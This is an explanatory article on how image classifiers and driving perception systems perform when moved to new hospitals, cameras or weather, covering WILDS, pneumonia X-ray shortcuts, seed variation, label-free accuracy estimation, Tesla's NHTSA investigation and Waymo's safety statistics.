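Camelyon17 comes from 50 slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A whole slide is too large for most networks, so Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half of the patches do, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

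iWildCam has 182 labels, one of which is "empty" and applies to about a third of the photographs. Rare species matter most to ecologists but hardly affect average accuracy, so the main score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the network's "ocelot" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of ocelots it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A network with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 score of 45%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species, weighted equally.

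| | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 3 hospitals, 302,436 patches | 243 cameras, 129,809 photographs |
| New images from the training sites | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| New sites for choosing settings | 1 hospital: 84.9% | 32 cameras: 37.4% |
| New sites for the final test | 1 hospital: 70.3% | 48 cameras: 31.0% |

To check whether the new hospital's slides were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the drop therefore came from the classifier's lack of training data from that hospital.

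The 93.2% baseline is too high, though, because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the network had already seen other tissue from the same patients. Part of the 23-point gap may therefore come from moving to new patients, which would also lower a network's score at a familiar hospital. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, accepts the same overlap within hospitals because keeping the slides apart had produced test and training sets with anywhere from 0.1% to 83% tumour.

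On iWildCam, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% when the network was tested on new cameras, while macro F1 fell by 16 points. The network had lower accuracy on the 32 cameras used for choosing settings (62.7%) than on the 48 test cameras, but a higher macro F1. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how many photographs were empty and which species appeared. The same network's measured performance can therefore depend on which new cameras are used to test it.

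WILDS can't show how often moving a classifier to a new site lowers its performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the drop was large. They examined several other real shifts but left them out because performance hardly changed.

### What changes from site to site

Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and the shade depends on the laboratory. Earlier research identified this variation in staining as the main difference between hospitals in similar data. Since networks for medical images often depend on colour, a new stain can remove or distort a useful cue. Scanners differ too. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals used the same scanner and the other two each used a different one.

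A developer who knows that slide colours will differ at a new hospital can vary the colours of the training images. Koh and colleagues note that such methods had closed the performance gap on a related dataset made from the same slides. They put colour-specific methods in a separate competition track because they wanted to compare methods that work without knowing what will change.

At the test hospital, those general methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 70.3%. Group DRO scored 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Scores varied a lot between training runs, so group DRO's deficit could be due to chance, but CORAL's is more than three standard errors. On the new cameras, CORAL did slightly better than ordinary training (32.8% against 31.0%), while IRM scored only 15.1%.

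Wildlife camera sites differ in lighting, camera angle, vegetation and local animals. Each camera also films the same background while it stays in place, so a classifier can learn to use a particular tree as a spurious cue for peccaries.

### Newer results

The original recipe still fails in the same way. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same kind of network on the three Camelyon17 training hospitals and got 96.6% on new patches from them, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two. Wizwand's *tumor detection* page, which collects published scores, lists a better method that got 91.4% at the test hospital. But as with ObjectNet, researchers have been comparing methods on the same test images for years, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well a method would work at a sixth hospital.

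Most current work in pathology uses foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides and then adapted to a task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether the images that each of ten models represents as most alike share a tissue type or only a hospital, and found that the models varied widely. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a later version of this test that covers 34 medical centres. *PRISM* moved eight foundation models between pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals and found that how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy depended mostly on the destination hospital.

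Many wildlife systems first run a detector to find the animal, then classify only that part of the picture. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes one that named the right species in 90.1% of images from new datasets, with a macro F1 of 90.2%. Its accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests it doesn't rely on any one habitat's background. These figures aren't comparable with iWildCam's 31.0%, because the species and photographs differ. Koh and colleagues also chose not to use such a detector, partly because its training images weren't public.

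### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

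| Trained on | Tested on the same source | Tested on the other of the two | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did no worse in Indiana than on either source alone. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each source separately, it scored only 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's. Its large apparent drop in Indiana is measured against the 0.931 it scored on the two sources combined, and that higher score is the result that needs explaining.

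Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ranks images by hospital alone, placing every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, therefore does well on a test set that combines the two. Based on the overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. The rule's AUC is the average of these two percentages, 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

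A network can follow this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It didn't need the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, although these differed between hospitals. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

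Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, since being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that it did. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on those two sources | AUC in Indiana |
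|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the familiar sources, which is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. The apparent harm to performance in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% interval for the balanced network is wide, from 0.645 to 0.819.

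Pneumonia rates differed partly because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive more readily than the other two labelling methods did. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were also too ill to leave the ward, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients.

The problem can also occur within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

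### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Tests on stored images miss problems that arise before an image reaches the classifier. Thailand has had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease could save ophthalmologists a lot of work. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such software on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of which were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

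In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who did the screening at eleven Thai clinics. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Image quality was one problem, and the system also had to fit into an existing routine in which a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. They report that nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs, so the software's value depended partly on who was using it.

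Leaving out poor photographs can greatly change a score. Suppose a system is right on 95% of gradable photographs, but a fifth of a clinic's patients have photographs too dark or blurred to grade. Then only 76% of patients get a correct answer. Accuracy on gradable photographs doesn't count the patients who get no answer and need another photograph or a trip to a specialist.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial that used the software during real appointments with 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, so it could work well in practice. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as signs of disease.

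### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A developer usually tests one trained network, but the same training procedure could have produced others with a different random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

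With underspecification, several rules can have the same error, and the training data give no reason to pick the one that will work elsewhere. This is slightly different from the problem with the cows, where ordinary training leads the classifier to rely on the background because that gives a lower error.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how they initialised the new parameters. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies. The last four rows give results for ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength.

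| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |
| Brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is half a point on ImageNet and 11 points on pixelated images. The small differences on ImageNet didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet the copies' scores were much closer together, so a new domain doesn't always separate them.

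The team repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, trained on photographs from four types of camera. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) could not account for the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical confidence curves on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth.

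Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain the difference for three of the four types tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, and four independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

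Accuracy on Camelyon17 can depend heavily on the random seed. Across ten runs, the standard deviation at the test hospital was 6.4 points, so the best and worst runs would typically be about 20 points apart. This isn't a clean case of underspecification, because the standard deviation at the familiar hospitals was also 5.2 points. In most of the other WILDS datasets, scores varied only slightly more on new domains than on old ones. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains and choosing settings on a separate one may have helped limit the variation.

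A test at a new site is therefore evidence about the particular network tested. If a company retrains its product, even on the same data, the old result may not apply to the retrained version.

### How many sites are enough?

On Camelyon17, a developer who tested only at the first new hospital would have expected about 85% accuracy at the second but found 70%. Testing at more sites gives stronger evidence about how a classifier will perform at future ones.

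Suppose the classifier would fail at a share $p$ of all future sites, where failure has a definition fixed in advance, such as accuracy below 80%. If testers choose $n$ sites at random, the probability that none of them shows a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$ after a perfect record:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Sites tested, none failing | Upper bound on the share of failing sites |
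|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A classifier that works at all five hospitals where it is tested could still fail at almost half of all hospitals. With no failures at 59 sites, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%. One failure among the 59 raises it to 7.8%, and bringing it back to 5% takes 93 sites with only one failure. Collecting more images at each site makes the result for that site more reliable but doesn't lower the bound. Even a site where the classifier passes on average may include a group of patients for whom it does badly, as the OODSelect subsets suggest.

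The formula assumes that the tested sites were drawn independently and at random from the same population as future sites. Camelyon17 doesn't meet this condition. All five hospitals are Dutch, and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Passing at a deliberately difficult site may be more reassuring than passing at a random one, but the formula can't convert that result into a percentage.

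iWildCam comes closer, because its makers assigned the cameras to training and test sets at random. If a classifier passed at all 48 test cameras, the bound would be about 6%, for cameras in the regions that the dataset covers. Cameras in the same reserve share animals and vegetation, though, so 48 of them may count as fewer than 48 independent sites.

Developers may have relevant knowledge that the formula leaves out. For example, a test on every common stain could justify more confidence than the number of hospitals suggests, provided that nothing but staining matters. That assumption can fail because of differences nobody planned for, such as one department at Mount Sinai storing its X-rays with the colours reversed.

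### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is the expensive part of testing a classifier at new sites. At 400 labelled images per site, 59 sites need 23,600 labels, many of them from medical specialists. Unlabelled images are much cheaper, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the classifier's behaviour on them.

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence. If it is 80% sure on average, it should be right 80% of the time, provided its confidence is well calibrated. Networks often lose this calibration in a new domain. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose using a threshold instead. They choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of familiar images with a confidence score $s(x)$ of at least $t$ equals the known accuracy, and then apply the same threshold to the new images:

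$$\Pr_{\text{old}}[s(x)\ge t]=\text{acc}_{\text{old}},\qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\Pr_{\text{new}}[s(x)\ge t]$$

If a classifier is 90% accurate at its own hospital, the threshold is the score that 90% of that hospital's images reach. If 75% of a new hospital's images reach that threshold, the classifier's estimated accuracy there is 75%.

Another method trains two networks that differ only in their seeds and uses how often they disagree to estimate their error rate. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, pairs disagreed on 16% of ImageNet's images, but their error was 24%. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%, and their error was 74%. Disagreement showed that ObjectNet was much harder, but it underestimated the error there by 23 points. The method misses any mistake that both networks make, since they agree on it. Two cow classifiers that both go by the background would agree on every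 picture, which would suggest an accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 10%.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many shifts. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
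| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the test contained new subtypes of the familiar classes. New subtypes could realistically appear at a new site, where a known class of animal may include a species missing from the training data.

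*ODP-Bench* is a larger comparison of ten methods, using 29 test sets and 1,444 trained models. For each test set, it measures the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and their true accuracies. It counts a method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7. The agreement column is for the method that uses the straight-line pattern in agreement between networks.

| Test set | Threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
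|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work best on artificial corruptions, which researchers had mostly tested them on, and poorly on images from new cameras and hospitals. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, the agreement method tended to rank the worse models higher. One of the two methods that worked there compares the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of labels in the familiar data. Its correlation was 0.80 on Camelyon17 but −0.79 on the chest X-rays, so its success on one medical task is not a reason to trust it on another.

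These correlations measure only how well a method ranks models, so unlike the errors Garg and colleagues report, they don't show how accurate its estimate for a single model would be.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled images can work for every kind of shift. Even with unlimited unlabelled images, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can't be determined without an assumption that fixes how the new images relate to their labels. Two ordinary assumptions can give different estimates for the same images, so the problem isn't limited to extreme cases such as a domain in which every label has reversed.

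Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. At the old hospital, half of the patients have the disease. Shadows appear on the X-rays of 90% of these patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so the classifier is 80% accurate. Overall, 60% of the X-rays there show a shadow, compared with 36% at a new hospital.

One explanation is that the disease is rarer there but looks the same, which is label shift. A shadow rate of 36% then means that 10% of patients are ill, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70, or 72%.

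The other explanation is covariate shift, in which a shadow means the same as before but fewer patients have one. At the old hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. If those rates hold at the new hospital, accuracy there is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%.

Any method that uses only the classifier and the unlabelled X-rays must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy would accept the classifier in one case and reject it in the other. Labels for 100 randomly chosen patients would probably be enough to tell which case applies, because about 10 of them would be ill in the first and about 35 in the second.

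## Driving systems: testing for conditions that were not foreseen

A hospital can check a classifier on a hundred of its own patients before relying on it, but a car can go from sunshine into fog within a minute, which leaves no time to collect labelled images. The car's perception system, the software that finds vehicles, people and lane markings in the sensor data, can encounter many kinds of new domain. Changes in weather and light affect the whole image. Another country may have different signs and traffic on the other side of the road. Moving a camera from a car's windscreen to the roof of a lorry changes the angle and apparent size of everything in view. A mattress lying in the lane changes only a small part of the image.

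### Recognising the limits

Developers can design a system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain, instead of making it work in all of these domains. The set might be certain streets in daylight without snow. Outside those conditions, the system should hand control to a driver, or stop safely if there isn't one. A system that isn't designed for dense fog therefore still has to recognise it in time to hand over or stop.

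Some limits are easy to enforce. Satellite positioning and a map can keep a car within a city, and a clock can keep it off the road at night. Limits on fog and glare are harder to enforce, because fog has no sharp edge and glare can appear at a bend and vanish seconds later. Software that recognises fog in camera images has usually learned from examples, so it too can fail to generalise. If its training images showed only fog, it may miss a cloud of dust. Unusual objects are harder still, because developers can't write rules for objects nobody has thought of.

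A warning must also come early enough for the driver to stop. At 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. If fog hides a stopped lorry until it is 60 metres away, a warning at that moment comes too late, so the system has to respond to the fog itself before the lorry is visible.

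### Clear days, fog, rain and darkness

*VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared object detectors trained only on street scenes from clear days. The training set had 19,395 images, with boxes around seven kinds of object, including cars, people and motorcycles. The table gives mean average precision in per cent. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together.

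| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog by day | Rain at dusk | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDGOD (older method) | 56.1 | 36.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 16.6 |
| Co-DETR | 68.1 | 50.4 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 |
| Co-DETR guided by DINOv3 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 29.0 |

Co-DETR, a newer general-purpose detector, beat SDGOD by 12 points on clear days but by less than two in rain at night. Adding DINOv3, the large network that learned from images without captions, raised the night-rain score by almost 11 points. Even so, the best detector scored 42 points lower in rain at night than on a clear day.

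Zhang and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen and trained the detector to copy its judgement of which parts of a picture are alike. For two positions with feature vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, the similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}$$

and the training penalises differences between the detector's similarities and DINOv3's. They also gave the detector DINOv3's features for each new picture, along with the average features of each class in the clear-day images. Copying the similarities alone raised Co-DETR's average over the five conditions by 1.6 points, while supplying the picture's features alone raised it by 5.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a strong pretrained network available while the detector runs, much as pretraining mattered more than the training objective in DomainBed.

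The average over classes hides large differences. From clear days to rain at night, the best detector's score fell from 87.4% to 47.6% on cars, from 73.5% to 22.6% on people and from 65.0% to 6.5% on motorcycles. The night-rain set has only 2,494 images, and if few of them show motorcycles, the 6.5% figure is imprecise.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues applied increasingly strong artificial weather to 2,000 images. As the weather grew stronger, Co-DETR missed more objects, but it still rarely confused one class with another, such as a car with a truck. Missed objects are a problem for a system that has to recognise its own limits, because a detector that has missed every car produces the same output as one pointed at an empty road.

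The scores are not estimates of how commercial systems perform, since carmakers can train on images of bad weather. They also don't show how much of each drop comes from unfamiliarity, because the foggy and rainy images show different scenes from the clear ones and may be harder for people as well. A detector trained on all five conditions would have been a useful comparison. DINOv3's own training images probably included plenty of fog and darkness, so these conditions were new to the detector but perhaps not to the network guiding it.

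### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when its cameras have a poor view. FSD can drive the car, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to deal with poor visibility.

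NHTSA opened its investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 17 October 2024, listing four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of reduced visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the system.

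On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must open before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA now alleges more specifically that the detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The investigation is therefore more about whether FSD detects its own limits in fog than about whether it can drive in those conditions.

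NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which was also the main kind of error in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. NHTSA says that the data "raise concerns" but has not concluded that the software is defective.

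Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

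The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that Tesla's own safety statistics may also miss some of the worst crashes, because a car sends no data if its communications equipment is destroyed.

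Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the number of miles that people drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. The case can show that the detection system misses some conditions, but showing whether FSD is more dangerous in them than an unassisted driver would require crash rates for both.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test the warning software. It also asks why a 2024 update changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" match the system's design. The request makes no findings on these points.

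Another question is whether changes meant to reduce false alarms caused the system to miss more real cases. Suppose fog makes visibility dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it gives 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore a warning that is wrong about ten times out of eleven. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more of the fog.

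NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). No recall or closure had become public by early December.

The same article describes another crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that the software was active. If his account is right, there was no attentive driver to act as the car's fallback.

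### Why 275 million miles?

A developer could instead try to show that a system is safe by driving it a long way. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far, using the same zero-failure bound that applies to hospitals and cameras. If $F$ is the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and $C$ is the required confidence, the number of miles without a failure must be

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

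In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. With $F = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ and $C = 0.95$, the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles of driving. The table gives the miles needed for each, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

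| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has a 20% chance of missing a real improvement of that size. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

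The figure of 275 million miles is for cars that can drive in all the conditions people can, which is why the comparison is with the national death rate. But the resulting bound on the cars' death rate applies only to the mix of conditions in which they drove. As with average accuracy, a different mix can change the overall rate even if the cars perform the same in each condition.

If nobody dies in the 275 million miles but dense fog makes up only 0.5% of them, the cars have driven about 1.4 million miles in fog. That is only enough to show that the death rate in fog is below 218 per 100 million miles, or 200 times the human average. In a region where fog makes up 5% of driving, the same record would be compatible with an overall death rate ten times the human average. If the cars never drove in snow, the record sets no limit on the death rate in snow. A major software update creates a further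 gap in the evidence, because the old version drove those miles.

### Simulations and scenario tests

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with methods such as simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. Simulations let testers create a rare situation as often as they like. If a car encounters a stopped lorry in fog once every million miles, meeting 299 of them on the road would take about 299 million miles, while a simulator could produce them in a day. If the car avoided all 299, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate at no more than 1% of such encounters, or one crash per 100 million miles.

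That estimate is reliable only if the simulated encounters are representative of real ones and the simulated fog affects the cameras as real fog does. ImageNet networks give some reason for caution, since their robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor guide to their robustness on new photographs. A track test with a real car and artificial fog avoids some of these problems but allows far fewer repetitions.

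Scenario tests also cover only the scenarios someone thinks to include. A team that lists fog, glare and rain can measure the failure rate for each, but the total will omit airborne dust if nobody listed it. Crash reports and near misses from ordinary driving can add such cases afterwards. Kalra and Paddock propose a similar approach to regulation, using results from pilot studies to revise safety requirements.

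### What driverless cars have shown

The best evidence in favour of deployed systems comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of an expected 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

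The benefit extends to people outside the cars. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study, covering 56 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The two figures may not use identical categories and benchmarks, so they don't prove that the cars improved, but they show no sign that the advantage shrank as the service grew.

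Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles only by coincidence. Their threshold requires a record without deaths, while Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries. Their benchmark also covers the whole country, whereas an earlier version of Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

About 89% of the miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest from Austin and Atlanta. None of these places has long, snowy winters. San Francisco is often foggy, so the record probably includes a lot of fog, but the city totals don't give a crash rate for it. If a taxi company suspends its service in severe weather, the record will contain few miles in those conditions, while the human benchmark may include drivers who went out anyway.

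The results can't be assumed to hold for Tesla's software either. According to Newsday, Tesla uses only cameras, while other autonomous vehicles add sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo's cars also stay within an area the company has chosen and have no driver to take over when visibility worsens.

Atlanta comes closest to a test in a new domain, because its road layouts and traffic patterns differ from those of the older service areas. Over more than 5.4 million miles there, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the system can work in a new city, though Waymo had chosen the city and prepared for it.

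A distance of 5.4 million miles is too short to show whether the cars have fewer of the most serious crashes. A typical driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over that distance, with a roughly 30% chance of having none. Even a record with no such crashes would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 13.5 million miles in Atlanta.
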